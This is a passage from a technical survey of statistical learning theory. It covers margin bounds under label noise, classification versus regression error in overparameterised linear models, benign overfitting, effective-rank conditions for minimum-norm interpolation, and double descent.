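Wrong labels can sharply reduce the margin even when R/γ would otherwise be small. In the two-cluster example, with d = 1,000,000, n = 10,000 and correct labels, the widest margin is about 2 and (R/γ)²/n is 0.25%. After 10% of the labels are flipped at random, some hyperplane still separates the training points, but it can only fit a flipped label by using that point's own noise, which is nearly perpendicular to the noise of every other point. This makes the weight vector much longer relative to the margin it achieves, so the widest margin falls to about 0.16 and (R/γ)²/n rises to 38%.

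More data does not reduce this figure while d remains far above n. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the squared length of the interpolator is about 4η(1 − η)n/96 for large n, so (R/γ)²/n settles at about 4η(1 − η).

A bound that allows some points to fall short of the margin works better with flipped labels. The unit vector from one centre to the other doesn't depend on the flips, and at γ = 1 only the 10% of points with wrong labels fall short. With the constant set to 1 and the δ terms omitted, Larsen and Schalburg's bound is 0.21 at n = 10,000 and 0.107 at n = 1,000,000. No classifier can have an error below 0.10 on labels with this much noise.

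But a training algorithm may return a vector with many more points short of the margin. Steinwart, in *Which data-dependent bounds are suitable for SVM's?*, examines this for support vector machines, which minimise λ‖w‖² plus the average of the shortfall max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩) or of its square. If the feature map is rich enough to approximate any continuous function and λ goes to zero slowly as n grows, the test error converges to the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can have.

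With the squared shortfall, the output at x approaches 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the label at x is +1. If p = 0.7, the output is 0.4, so the margin is 0.4 for a point with the likelier label and −0.4 for a point with the other label. Both fall short of a target of γ = 0.5. These margins are in units of the output, because the length of w is no longer fixed at one. In general, every point where the less likely label has probability above (1 − γ)/2 raises the bound, even if the point has the likelier label.

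Steinwart's simplest case has a single feature, equal to +1 or −1, with which the label agrees 70% of the time. For γ = 0.5 and any choice of λ, the share of training points that fall short of the margin tends to 100%. The bound is then useless, although the classifier attains the Bayes error of 30%. This failure depends on fixing γ in advance. A theorem that covers all margins at once would let us choose γ = 0.3 after training, and only the 30% of points with the rarer label would fall short. This helps less when the amount of noise varies between regions, because a γ small enough for the noisiest regions makes (R/γ)²/n large.

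Without the square, the output approaches +1 or −1 wherever one label is more likely than the other. The share of points that fall short of the margin is then close to the Bayes error, except in regions where both labels are equally likely. Steinwart's remaining objection is that the other term in the bound is too large. In Bartlett's version of the bound, which Steinwart examines, this term is 2.9 at n = 1,000,000, for features of length at most 1, γ = 0.5 and λ = n^(−1/5). This objection is much weaker now, because the main quantity in the bound, 1/(γ√(λn)), is only 0.008 here, and the rest comes from large constants and from logarithms that later proofs have mostly removed.

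Noise also weakens bounds that rely on a few training points determining the classifier. Steinwart shows that, with the squared shortfall, the share of points that affect the solution is in the limit at least the probability that a point falls where the label is uncertain. If every label has even a 1% chance of being wrong, practically all points affect the solution and such a bound gives no useful guarantee. With the unsquared shortfall, the share is at least the Bayes error in the limit. For a Bayes error of 10%, the bound he considers, one of the sharpest of its kind at the time, cannot fall below about 30%.

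Label noise harms learning itself far less. *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (2017) considers log-concave features with mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance. Its results imply that if each label is wrong with probability η < 1/2, the excess risk in classification can be of order d/((1 − 2η)n), and it proves a matching lower bound. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore raises this rate by a factor of only 1.25.

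## Predicting the sign and predicting the value

In the comparisons so far, the data and the constraint on the weights often changed together with the loss. To isolate the effect of the test loss, we can fit one predictor to labels of +1 and −1, then score its values and its signs separately.

### From squared error to classification error

Let f(x) = E[y|x]. If the label at x is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, then f(x) = 2p − 1, and the sign of f(x) is the more likely label. The function f minimises expected squared error over all predictors, and its sign minimises the error rate over all classifiers. Let g be the fitted predictor, and let e = E[(g(x) − f(x))²] be its excess squared error relative to f.

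Where g and f have the same sign, g makes no extra mistakes. Where the signs differ, g picks the less likely label, which raises the probability of a mistake by |f(x)|. The excess classification error is therefore the average of |f(x)| over the points of disagreement, with all other points counted as zero. At a point of disagreement, zero lies between f(x) and g(x), so |f(x)| is at most |g(x) − f(x)|. This gives two bounds:

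- The excess classification error is at most the average of |g(x) − f(x)|, which is at most √e.
- If |f(x)| ≥ h at every x, then |f(x)| ≤ f(x)²/h ≤ (g(x) − f(x))²/h at each point of disagreement, so the excess classification error is at most e/h.

Suppose that f is linear in the features and that least squares has e = d/n = 0.01. This is roughly true when d = 100, n = 10,000 and the noise variance is 1, the largest that ±1 labels allow. Under the first bound, the sign of the least-squares estimate is wrong at most 10 percentage points more often than the sign of f. If the more likely label has probability at least 75% everywhere, then h = 0.5 and the second bound is 2 percentage points. Without label noise, h = 1 and the second bound is 1 percentage point.

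Neither bound can be improved without further assumptions. Let every label be +1 with probability 55%, so that f = 0.1 everywhere, and let g be just below zero. Then e is 0.01, and g is wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%. This 10-point increase is the largest that both bounds allow.

Real problems often lie between these cases, with some uncertain labels but not many. If the share of points with |f(x)| ≤ t is at most t, for every t, then those points contribute at most t² to the excess classification error, and the others contribute at most e/t. With the best t, the sum is about 1.9e^(2/3). This is 8.8 percentage points for e = 0.01. For e = 0.0001 it is 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1 percentage point from √e.

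All these bounds compare g with f. When f is not linear, e includes the distance between f and the best linear predictor, which more data does not reduce. If the features are standard Gaussians and the label is the sign of x₁, the best linear predictor is 0.80x₁. Its squared distance from f is 0.36, so the bounds allow an error rate of 36%, although this predictor classifies every point correctly.

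### Survival and contamination

That example also shows why no reverse inequality holds. Multiplying g by 0.1 leaves every predicted label unchanged but makes most of the predicted values inaccurate. Muthukumar and colleagues make this precise in a model for which they give exact formulas for both errors.

The features in their model are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances λ₁, …, λ_d. The response is a single feature, number t, rescaled to have variance 1, and the label is its sign. Two numbers describe any fitted weight vector ŵ:

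- The survival SU is the fitted weight on feature t divided by the true one.
- The contamination CN is the standard deviation of what all the other features add to the prediction, √(Σ λⱼŵⱼ²) over j ≠ t.

At a new point the response is U and the prediction is SU·U + CN·V, where U and V are independent standard Gaussians. The expected squared error is therefore

(1 − SU)² + CN².

For positive SU, the predicted sign is wrong when V/U is below −SU/CN. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussians has a Cauchy distribution, so the probability of this is

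1/2 − (1/π) arctan(SU/CN).

| SU | CN | Squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 82 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 47% |

Predicting zero everywhere gives a squared error of 1. The predictor with SU = 0.1 and CN = 0.01 does only slightly better, although it gets the sign right 97% of the time. Squared error is low only when SU is close to 1 and CN is close to 0, but the predicted signs are accurate whenever CN is much smaller than SU.

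The first three predictors in the table are scalar multiples of one another. Rescaled by the best factor, any ŵ has squared error CN²/(SU² + CN²), which is 0.0099 for these three. Someone who has a good classifier of this kind and wants to predict values therefore only needs to estimate that factor. If the predictor interpolates, estimating the factor requires fresh responses, because the errors on the training points are all zero.

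### Three regimes

Muthukumar and colleagues then study survival and contamination for the minimum-norm interpolator when d is much larger than n. Their covariance model has two levels of variance. Of the d = nᵖ features, where p > 1, s = nʳ are strong, where r < 1. The strong features together have a share n^(−q) of the total variance, which is d. Raising q weakens them until, at q = p − r, all features have the same variance. The response is one of the strong features.

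The interpolator fits the real-valued responses in the regression task and their signs in the classification task. As n grows, the errors tend to the following limits.

| Range of q | Squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| q < 1 − r | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − r < q < 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 | 1 | 0 |
| q > 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 | 1 | 50% |

We can recover both thresholds from approximations. The survival is about nλ/(nλ + S), where λ is the variance of each strong feature and S is the total variance of the weak features. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (Liu and Xia, 2026) uses this scale for general covariances. Here nλ/S is about n^(1−r−q), so the survival tends to 1 when q is below 1 − r and shrinks like n^(1−r−q) when q is above it. Most of the contamination comes from the weak features and is about √(n/d) = n^(−(p−1)/2). Regression fails once the survival starts to shrink.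 Classification fails only when the survival shrinks faster than the contamination, which happens at the second threshold. Adding weak features raises that threshold because spreading the contamination over more features makes it smaller.

Muthukumar and colleagues ran an experiment with n = 529, p = 3/2 and r = 1/2, which gives d = 12,167 features, 23 of them strong, and thresholds at q = 0.5 and q = 0.75. They varied q and plotted the interpolator's squared error and classification error, along with the classification error of the maximum-margin classifier. The two classification curves were nearly the same. In a second experiment they increased n with d = n^(3/2), and the errors moved towards the limits in the theorem.

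The next table applies the approximations to the same p and r. The values are calculated and not measured.

| q | Squared error, n = 529 | Classification error, n = 529 | Squared error, n = 1,000,000 | Classification error, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 8% | 0.001 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12% | 0.25 | 2% |
| 0.625 | 0.49 | 19% | 0.72 | 7% |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 30% | 0.94 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 45% | 0.999 | 49% |

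At n = 529 the change from one regime to the next is gradual. The row for q = 0.625 lies in the middle regime, where a larger sample, with the number of features increased to match, increases the squared error but reduces the classification error. Regression fails there almost entirely because of shrinkage. At n = 1,000,000, multiplying the fitted weights by the best common factor would reduce the squared error from 0.72 to about 0.03.

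Replacing the responses with their signs multiplies the survival by √(2/π), about 0.80, in the limit. Flipping each label with probability ν multiplies it by a further 1 − 2ν. Neither factor depends on n, so the thresholds stay the same.

### When the training loss stops mattering

The classification and regression results so far concern the minimum-norm interpolator, which comes from the squared loss. Classification theory usually studies the maximum-margin classifier. The two are the same vector when there are enough features, as in the margin experiment.

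The interpolator differs from the maximum-margin vector only in that yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ must equal 1 at every training point, rather than be at least 1. We can write the interpolator as a sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ with coefficients aᵢ. It has the widest margin if and only if no aᵢ is negative. If some aᵢ is negative, letting yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ exceed 1 at that point would allow a shorter w. When d is much larger than n and the features are independent with unit variance, the training points are again nearly perpendicular, so each aᵢ is close to 1/d and therefore positive.

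For such features, the theorem that guaranteed this in the margin experiment would need 33,702 features at n = 529. In the two-level model, Muthukumar and colleagues found that all training points lay exactly on the margin from about q = 0.7, with only 12,167 features. Their general theorem covers any Gaussian covariance and all labellings at once. It requires the total variance to be at least

72(n√(ln n)·√(Σλⱼ²) + n^(3/2) ln n·λ₁ + 1),

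where λ₁ is the largest variance. In the two-level model, p > 2 and q > 3/2 − r are enough for large n. With p = 3 and r = 1/2, for example, the error of the maximum-margin classifier goes to zero for every q between 1 and 1.5, while the squared error of minimum-norm regression goes to 1.

When the data are separable, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin vector. On the squared loss, starting from zero, it converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. In these high-dimensional settings both procedures produce the same classifier, so any difference between classification and regression must come from the test loss.

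The training loss does matter when there are few features. For example, with d = 100 standard Gaussian features, n = 10,000 samples and labels equal to the sign of x₁, least squares has SU = 0.80 and CN = 0.06, so its classification error is about 2.4%. With a hundred times as much data, the error falls only to 0.24%, because CN shrinks like √(d/n). A linear classifier that makes no training errors has an error of order d/n by Balcan and Long's result, so the same increase in data reduces its error a hundredfold.

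### When the linear model is wrong

The model with survival and contamination assumes that the response is exactly linear in the features. Shamir (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, drops this assumption and finds a further difference between the tasks. Benign overfitting means that a predictor fits noisy training data exactly and still approaches the best possible test error. Shamir splits the features into a block u, which has a fixed dimension k and an arbitrary distribution, and a high-dimensional block z, whose values at different training points are nearly perpendicular.

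Let v be the fitted weights on u. To interpolate a training point, the predictor has to make up the remainder y − ⟨v, u⟩ using the point's own z. This adds about (y − ⟨v, u⟩)²/‖z‖² to the squared length of the whole weight vector. The minimum-norm interpolator keeps the sum of these costs low, so as n and d grow, v approaches the minimiser of

E[(y − ⟨v, u⟩)²/‖z‖²].

The block z has a negligible effect on new predictions. But v solves a weighted least-squares problem, while the test loss is unweighted. If the linear model in u is correct, the weighted and unweighted problems have the same solution. Otherwise their solutions generally differ, and the excess risk doesn't go to zero.

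In one of Shamir's examples, u is uniform on [−a, a], y = exp(u), and the variance of the features in z is proportional to y. The weighting then divides each term by a quantity proportional to exp(u). This cancels the relationship between u and y, so the fitted weight on u tends to zero. For a = 1, the best weight is 1.10, and the excess risk tends to 0.41, the same as that of always predicting zero.

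A correct linear model is not enough for benign overfitting under losses other than the squared loss. The same interpolator has zero training loss under both the squared loss and the absolute loss, but the best predictor is the mean of the response for the squared loss and the median for the absolute loss. If the noise follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the interpolator learns to add 1 to its predictions, but adding 0.69, the median of the noise, would minimise the expected absolute loss. When the mean and median differ like this, overfitting cannot be benign for both losses.

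For classification, the maximum-margin vector only has to reach yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1, so a point that v already places beyond the margin costs nothing. Shamir proves that v asymptotically minimises

E[max(0, 1 − y⟨v, u⟩)²/‖z‖²].

This is a weighted form of the squared shortfall from Steinwart's analysis of support vector machines. Minimising it often gives the lowest classification error, because it rewards correct signs whatever the weights are, but not always, as Shamir's counterexample shows. Suppose u is bounded, some hyperplane separates the clean labels with a positive margin, and each label is then flipped with probability ν. Under mild conditions, benign overfitting occurs for every ν up to a positive level that depends on the distribution. If the points also vary symmetrically around a single separating direction, it occurs for every ν below 1/2.

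These results require a very large d. In Shamir's main regression example, d must grow faster than n³ ln d, and he notes a similar requirement for the classification results.

### Label noise, an intercept and combined inputs

The more recent studies mostly concern two clusters with centres at μ and −μ. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, bound the error of the maximum-margin classifier when a fraction η of the labels is wrong. If Σ is the covariance of the noise around the centres, the error on new noisy labels is, in the basic version of their model, at most

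η + c‖Σ‖/(1 − 2η)² · (ηn/tr(Σ) + 1/‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

Here ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction and c is a constant. The noise need not be Gaussian, and the noise vectors may differ substantially in length, provided certain moments are finite and tr(Σ) is large enough. Without label noise, the first term in the brackets disappears, and moving the centres apart reduces the bound towards zero.

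With label noise, the term ηn/tr(Σ) remains however far apart the centres are. When the signal is strong, the fitted vector's output at the centre of the positive cluster is about 1 − 2η, the average label there. The vector fits the rest of each label, 2η for a correct one and −2(1 − η) for a flipped one, through the point's own noise. These remainders do not shrink as ‖μ‖ grows, so neither does the contamination they cause. Hashimoto and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same three terms in a more restricted setting, so the extra term is not an artefact of the proof.

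For Gaussian noise with comparable variance in all directions and d much larger than n², they find that benign overfitting occurs exactly when ‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4). With n = 1,000 and d = 100 million, this threshold is about 18 standard deviations of the noise in one direction, while the whole noise vector is about 10,000 standard deviations long.

Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, study the same kind of clusters with a general covariance, using ridge regression on the labels. With flipped labels and a very large ‖μ‖, their error bound depends only on the covariance, and the conditions for benign overfitting are the same as in regression. This fits the analysis in terms of survival and contamination. Classification is easier in the middle regime because it tolerates a small SU, but this advantage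 disappears once the signal is strong enough to survive anyway. Both tasks then depend on how well the weak directions absorb the noise. Tsigler and colleagues prove only one side of the bound for noisy labels, although they expect it to describe the true behaviour.

Tsigler and colleagues show that, without label noise, the fitted vector behaves like (Σ + (Λ/n)I)⁻¹μ when ‖μ‖ is large enough, where Λ is the ridge penalty plus the total variance of the weak directions. The best classifier is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. The fit therefore corrects for the covariance in the strong directions and leaves μ as it is in the weak ones.

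Most of this theory leaves out the intercept, although practical classifiers nearly always have one. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, adds it as a feature that equals 1 for every point. This gives all the noise vectors a shared component, so they are further from perpendicular. The proof then requires a larger tr(Σ), of order n² when the noise has the best moments that the model allows, and n²/η with label noise. If all directions have equal variance, the theory without an intercept already required d of order n³, so adding the intercept doesn't change the requirement. Kondo notes that these conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

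For one relevant direction with variance λ and any covariance in the remaining directions, Liu and Xia give a single criterion. Set aside the k strongest of the other directions, with k chosen so that no remaining direction dominates. Let S be the sum of the remaining variances and R the square of S divided by the sum of their squares. The excess classification error of the minimum-norm interpolator goes to zero when

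(1 + S/(nλ))² (k/n + n/R)

does, and only then if k stays below a fixed fraction of n. The first factor is one over the squared survival, and the second is the scale of the squared contamination.

They use the criterion to study the effect of adding a second group of features to the first. In one construction, each group alone fails at both classification and regression, and the combined features succeed at classification but still fail at regression. In another, each group alone succeeds at both tasks, and combining them makes only regression fail. The second construction is a weaker demonstration than it sounds, because each group alone carries almost no information about the labels in the limit, which makes the best achievable error easy to match.

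### Recovering the weights of a classifier

A researcher who wants to know which features drive a label needs the weights themselves, and for that task d returns even when the data are binary. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, work out how many samples this takes. Their features are independent standard Gaussians, and the label is +1 with probability

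1/(1 + e^(−β⟨w\*, x⟩)),

where w\* has length one. The number β sets the noise level, from coin flips at β = 0 to labels without noise as β goes to infinity. The goal is an estimate within distance ε of w\*. Up to constants and logarithms, the smallest sufficient sample size is

- d/(β²ε²) if β is at most about 1,
- d/(βε²) if β is between about 1 and 1/ε,
- d/ε if β is above about 1/ε.

The table uses d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 and sets the constants to 1.

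| β | Error rate of the true weight vector | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 10,000,000 |
| 1 | 33% | 100,000 |
| 5 | 11% | 20,000 |
| 10 | 5% | 10,000 |
| no label noise | 0% | 10,000 |

When the labels are very noisy, the problem resembles least squares with noise variance σ² = 1/β², where reaching an error of ε takes about σ²d/ε² samples. Without noise, the error falls at the faster rate of separable classification. The sample size is proportional to d in every row.

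The lower bound for the noisier cases comes from counting information. There are exponentially many (in d) directions near w\* that an estimate with error ε has to tell apart, so the sample must supply an amount of information proportional to d. Two weight vectors a distance of order ε apart give almost the same label probabilities, and one label supplies information of order ε²β·min(β, 1.6) at most. The exact theorem says that an expected error of at most ε requires

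n ≥ [(d − 1) ln 2 − ln 4]/(32ε²β·min(β, 1.6)).

At β = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,160 samples for d = 1,000 and about 2.2 million for d = 1,000,000.

A simple method averages the vectors yx over the sample and rescales the result to length one. It attains the best rate when β is at most about 1, but it needs on the order of d/ε² samples no matter how little noise the labels contain, so Hsu and Mazumdar need other estimators for larger β.

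Even in this model, predicting labels is easier than recovering weights. At β = 1, an estimate at distance 0.1 from w\* gives a different label from w\* on 3.2% of new points. These points lie close to the boundary, where the labels are almost random, so the error rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. The shortage of uncertain points behind the e^(2/3) bound helps in the same way, and Hsu and Mazumdar note that it improves bounds on classification error but not on parameter error.

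With Gaussian features of equal variance, both tasks still depend on d. When one direction is strong and the others are weak, classification can need far fewer samples than estimating the weights. For example, suppose x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the other 999 features are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 0.01, and the label follows the logistic model with β = 1 and depends only on x₁. Averaging yx over 100 samples gives a weight of about 0.46 on x₁, while the other features together change a prediction by only about 0.0003. The resulting classifier almost certainly has the lowest possible error rate, 27%. An unconstrained maximum-likelihood fit needs about 5 billion samples to reduce the expected squared error of the weights to 0.01. With a million weak features instead of 999, 100 samples are still enough for the classifier, but estimating the weights to the same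 accuracy takes about 5 trillion.

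## What replaces the parameter count when least squares interpolates

When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training responses exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them,

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Extra parameters can make its error smaller, depending on how the variance of the features is spread over the d directions.

### The second descent

Substituting y = Xw\* + ε splits ŵ into Πw\* and Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where Π projects onto the n-dimensional subspace that the training feature vectors span. For independent standard Gaussian features and d of at least n + 2, Belkin and colleagues show that the expected excess risk is

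‖w\*‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1).

The first term is the bias. The subspace has a uniformly random orientation, so on average the projection keeps a fraction n/d of the squared length of w\* and loses the rest.

The second term, the variance, is the least-squares formula σ²d/(n − d − 1) with n and d exchanged. When d < n, a weight is hard to estimate if the other columns of X can nearly reproduce its column. When d > n, fitting a response requires a long weight vector if a combination of the other rows nearly reproduces its row, because only a long weight vector can give the row and that combination different predictions. Each new feature makes the rows easier to tell apart and lets the interpolator spread the noise over more weights.

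The table uses n = 1,000 and σ² = 1.

| Parameters d | Variance | Share of the signal lost | Excess risk if ‖w\*‖² = 1 | Excess risk if ‖w\*‖² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10.1 | 9% | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| 1,800 | 1.25 | 44% | 1.70 | 3.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 1.01 | 4.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Predicting zero | 0 | 100% | 1 | 5 |

The error rises to infinity around d = n and then falls again. Belkin and co-workers named this shape double descent in 2019, but published analyses of the peak go back at least to 1989. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points out that some of the earlier work plotted the error against the number of samples instead of d. In such a plot, the peak means that more data can increase the error. With d = 1,100 and ‖w\*‖² = 1, going from 500 to 1,000 samples raises the excess risk from 1.4 to 10.2.

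A second descent need not lead to good predictions. In the column for ‖w\*‖² = 1, the interpolator never does better than predicting zero, and the same holds whenever ‖w\*‖² is at most σ². With a stronger signal, the error falls to a minimum, near d = 1,800 for ‖w\*‖² = 5, and then rises towards the error of predicting zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives this behaviour and shows that, when the features have equal variance, ridge regression with the best penalty beats the interpolator at every ratio d/n. For d = 1,100 and ‖w\*‖² = 5, the best penalty reduces the excess risk from 10.6 to about 2.0. It also removes the peak at d = n, so the peak comes from fitting without a penalty.

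Each row of the table is a separate problem with its own w\*. Belkin and colleagues also follow a single problem, with 100 features, 40 samples, ‖w\*‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, and vary how many of the features the model uses. If features enter in random order, the test error starts at 1.04 with none, diverges around 40 and falls to its minimum of 0.67 with all 100, where the model is overparameterised. If instead the squared weights fall off like 1/j² and features enter in order of importance, the lowest test error is about 0.12, with 14 features. Using all 100 features makes sense in this problem for someone who doesn't know which ones matter.

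Even an interpolator that knew w\* and the covariance of the features could not avoid the variance term. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) show that for Gaussian features, the best possible interpolator has expected excess risk σ²n/(d − n − 1), whatever the covariance. Any method that fits noisy data exactly therefore needs more than 11n parameters to keep this risk below 0.1σ².

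### Weak directions as a ridge penalty

When all directions have equal variance, the interpolator can reduce the noise term only by losing nearly all of the signal. It can avoid this loss if a few directions have most of the variance and w\* lies along them.

Suppose k directions are strong and the others are weak, with variances λ_{k+1}, …, λ_d that sum to S. Let U contain the strong features of the training points and Z the weak ones, so that XXᵀ = UUᵀ + ZZᵀ. If there are far more than n weak directions of similar variance, the points' weak parts are nearly perpendicular to each other and have squared lengths of about S. ZZᵀ is then close to S times the identity, just as XXᵀ was close to d times the identity for isotropic features.

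The fitted weights on the strong features are then

Uᵀ(UUᵀ + S·I)⁻¹y.

This is the formula for ridge regression on the strong features alone, with penalty λ = S/n. Neither the penalty nor the set of strong directions is an input to the algorithm. The penalty arises because, as in Shamir's analysis of benign overfitting, fitting a residual with the point's own weak features adds the squared residual divided by S to the squared length of the coefficient vector. Fitting the responses with the strong features adds less to this squared length as long as S is well below n times the variance of those features.

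The weak features fit whatever the ridge regression leaves over, which is mostly noise. Their weights are a sum over the training points of each point's weak part multiplied by its residual and divided by S. At a training point, the point's own term contributes S/S = 1 times the residual, so the fit is exact. Each training point's weak part therefore works much like the private feature in Freund and Schapire's proof for data that no hyperplane separates. A new point's weak part is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Each training point adds a small random error with variance of about σ²(Σλⱼ²)/S², where the sum runs over the weak directions, and the n errors together have variance σ²n/M, with

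M = S²/Σλⱼ².

M is the effective rank of the weak directions. It equals their number when they have equal variances and is smaller otherwise. The strong features cost at most about σ²k/n, as in ordinary least squares with k parameters, so the total contribution of noise is about

σ²(k/n + n/M).

With n = 1,000 samples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak directions with equal variances, noise contributes about σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000) = 0.011σ² to the error, although d/n is about 1,000.

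The total variance S of the weak directions determines how much of the signal the fit retains. The values in the next table come from the approximation above, with σ² = 1 and w\* a unit vector in the strong directions.

| Total weak variance S | Implied ridge penalty | Signal lost | Error from noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25% | 0.004 | 0.25 |
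| 100,000 | 100 | 98% | 0.001 | 0.98 |

With S = 10, the interpolator fits 1,000 noisy responses exactly and predicts almost as well as least squares using only the right ten features.

### The effective-rank theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turn this argument into a theorem for arbitrary covariances, in which the variances need not fall into two groups. Sort them so that λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and for each k define two effective ranks of the directions after the first k:

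r_k = (Σ_{j>k} λⱼ)/λ_{k+1}, and M_k = (Σ_{j>k} λⱼ)²/(Σ_{j>k} λⱼ²).

Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where the constant b depends only on the tails of the feature distribution. This is the first split at which all eigenvalues of the weak part ZZᵀ are within a constant factor of one another, so that ZZᵀ behaves like a multiple of the identity.

If k\* is at least a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise the contribution of noise is, up to constants,

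σ²(k\*/n + n/M_{k\*}).

The lower bound holds for the expected excess risk, while the upper bound holds with probability 1 − δ and has an extra factor of log(1/δ). The theorem assumes that the linear model is correct, that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that the features are a rotation of independent coordinates with equally light tails. In the example with ten strong directions and S = 10, r₉ is 11 and r₁₀ is a million, so k\* is 10 for any b up to 1,000.

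Their bound on the bias is coarser. Later work sharpened it, and Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, restate the resulting conditions. Overfitting is benign if and only if four quantities go to zero as n grows:

- σ²k\*/n, the cost of estimating the strong weights,
- σ²n/M_{k\*}, the noise that the weak directions pass on to new predictions,
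- the squared length of the true weights in the strong directions times S/n, which measures the shrinkage by the implicit ridge penalty,
- the part of the signal that lies in the weak directions, which the interpolator loses.

These conditions are hard to meet when the variances decay steadily. Suppose direction j has variance 1/j, with n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000. Setting b = 1 gives k\* = 109 and M ≈ 9,100, so each noise term is about 0.11σ² and the total is 0.22σ². With variances 1/j², r_k is about k + 1. Then k\* is about as large as n, and the excess risk stays above a constant times σ² however much data there is. With the penalty set to zero, Cheng and Montanari's formula gives a noise contribution of about σ². For the same variances and n = 10,000, ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty had a bound of 0.006. A small effective dimension therefore makes ridge regression accurate,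 but an interpolator also needs a long tail of weak directions to spread the noise across.

Bartlett and colleagues find that, for a fixed covariance with infinitely many directions, overfitting is benign only if the variances decay at almost exactly the rate 1/j. Variances proportional to 1/(j lnᵝ(j + 1)) meet the condition if β > 1, but they fail it if j is replaced by any other power of j. The condition is much less strict when the dimension d is finite but grows with n. For example, if the variances decay exponentially apart from a small constant added to each, overfitting is benign when d grows faster than n and the sum of the added constants grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small in n.

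When w\* lies along the strong directions, a positive ridge penalty may not help. Hastie and colleagues study a model in which every feature is a noisy combination of a few hidden variables that determine the response. The error falls steadily as d/n increases beyond 1, and for large d/n the best explicit penalty is zero, because the weak directions already shrink the estimate enough.

### Can the norm explain it?

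The norm is a natural candidate to replace the parameter count because it made classification bounds dimension-free, but it grows when the weight vector has to fit noise. With S = 10 in the example, the interpolator has a squared norm of about 100, compared with 1 for w\*.

Zhou and co-workers study this in a limiting case of the two-group model, where the number of weak directions goes to infinity first and S then grows more slowly than n. The squared length B² of the interpolator is about σ²n/S. If S is much larger than the total strong variance, the average squared length R² of a feature vector is about S, so the Rademacher complexity BR/√n is about σ for every n. The same cancellation made the margin bound useless for isotropic features.

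They prove that uniform convergence fails over the ball of weight vectors no longer than the interpolator, because the largest difference between training and test error in this ball goes to infinity. A rough calculation for the example with S = 10 shows why. With 1,000 samples, the sample variance along some combination of the ten strong directions is off by about 0.2. A vector that differs from w\* by 9 along this combination fits in the ball, and its training and test errors differ by about 0.2 × 81 = 16, compared with a noise variance of 1.

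Shrinking the class doesn't solve the problem, even if it contains only the predictors that the algorithm produces on typical datasets. Zhou and colleagues (2020) show this by following an argument of Nagarajan and Kolter. If there is no signal, reversing the sign of every weak feature in the training set gives a dataset that is as likely as the original, and its interpolator has a test error near σ². But this interpolator predicts −y at every point in the original data, so its training error there is 4σ². Any bound on the absolute difference between the two errors must therefore be at least 3σ². The result has limited force because a guarantee only needs to rule out predictors with low training error and high test error, and this interpolator has the opposite problem.

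Uniform convergence works if we apply it only to predictors with zero training error. The largest test error among interpolators whose norm is at most α times the minimum tends to α²σ². When α = 1, this is σ², the best possible test error. An interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum has a test error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

We can derive the factor α² from the extra length an interpolator needs to hide an error. Changing the weight on a strong feature of variance 1 by t raises the test error by t². To keep the training fit exact, the weak features must cancel the change at all n training points, which adds about t²n/S to the squared length. The shortest interpolator has squared length σ²n/S, so one that is α times as long has an extra (α² − 1)σ²n/S. This allows t² = (α² − 1)σ², which raises the test error to α²σ². In the example, increasing the squared length from 100 to 121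 allows a hidden error of 0.21.

Neither a small norm nor interpolation is enough alone. Some predictors with small norm have training and test errors that are far apart, and interpolators with large norm can have arbitrarily large test error.

### One inequality for least squares and interpolation

Bounds that improve when the training error is small are called optimistic rates. Srebro and colleagues proved one for general smooss losses in 2010, but with a factor of 200,000 ln³n. When the complexity shrinks with n, this factor only means that the bound needs more data to become small. But the complexity of a noisy interpolator stays at σ, and at n = 1,000 the bound is about 66 million times σ².

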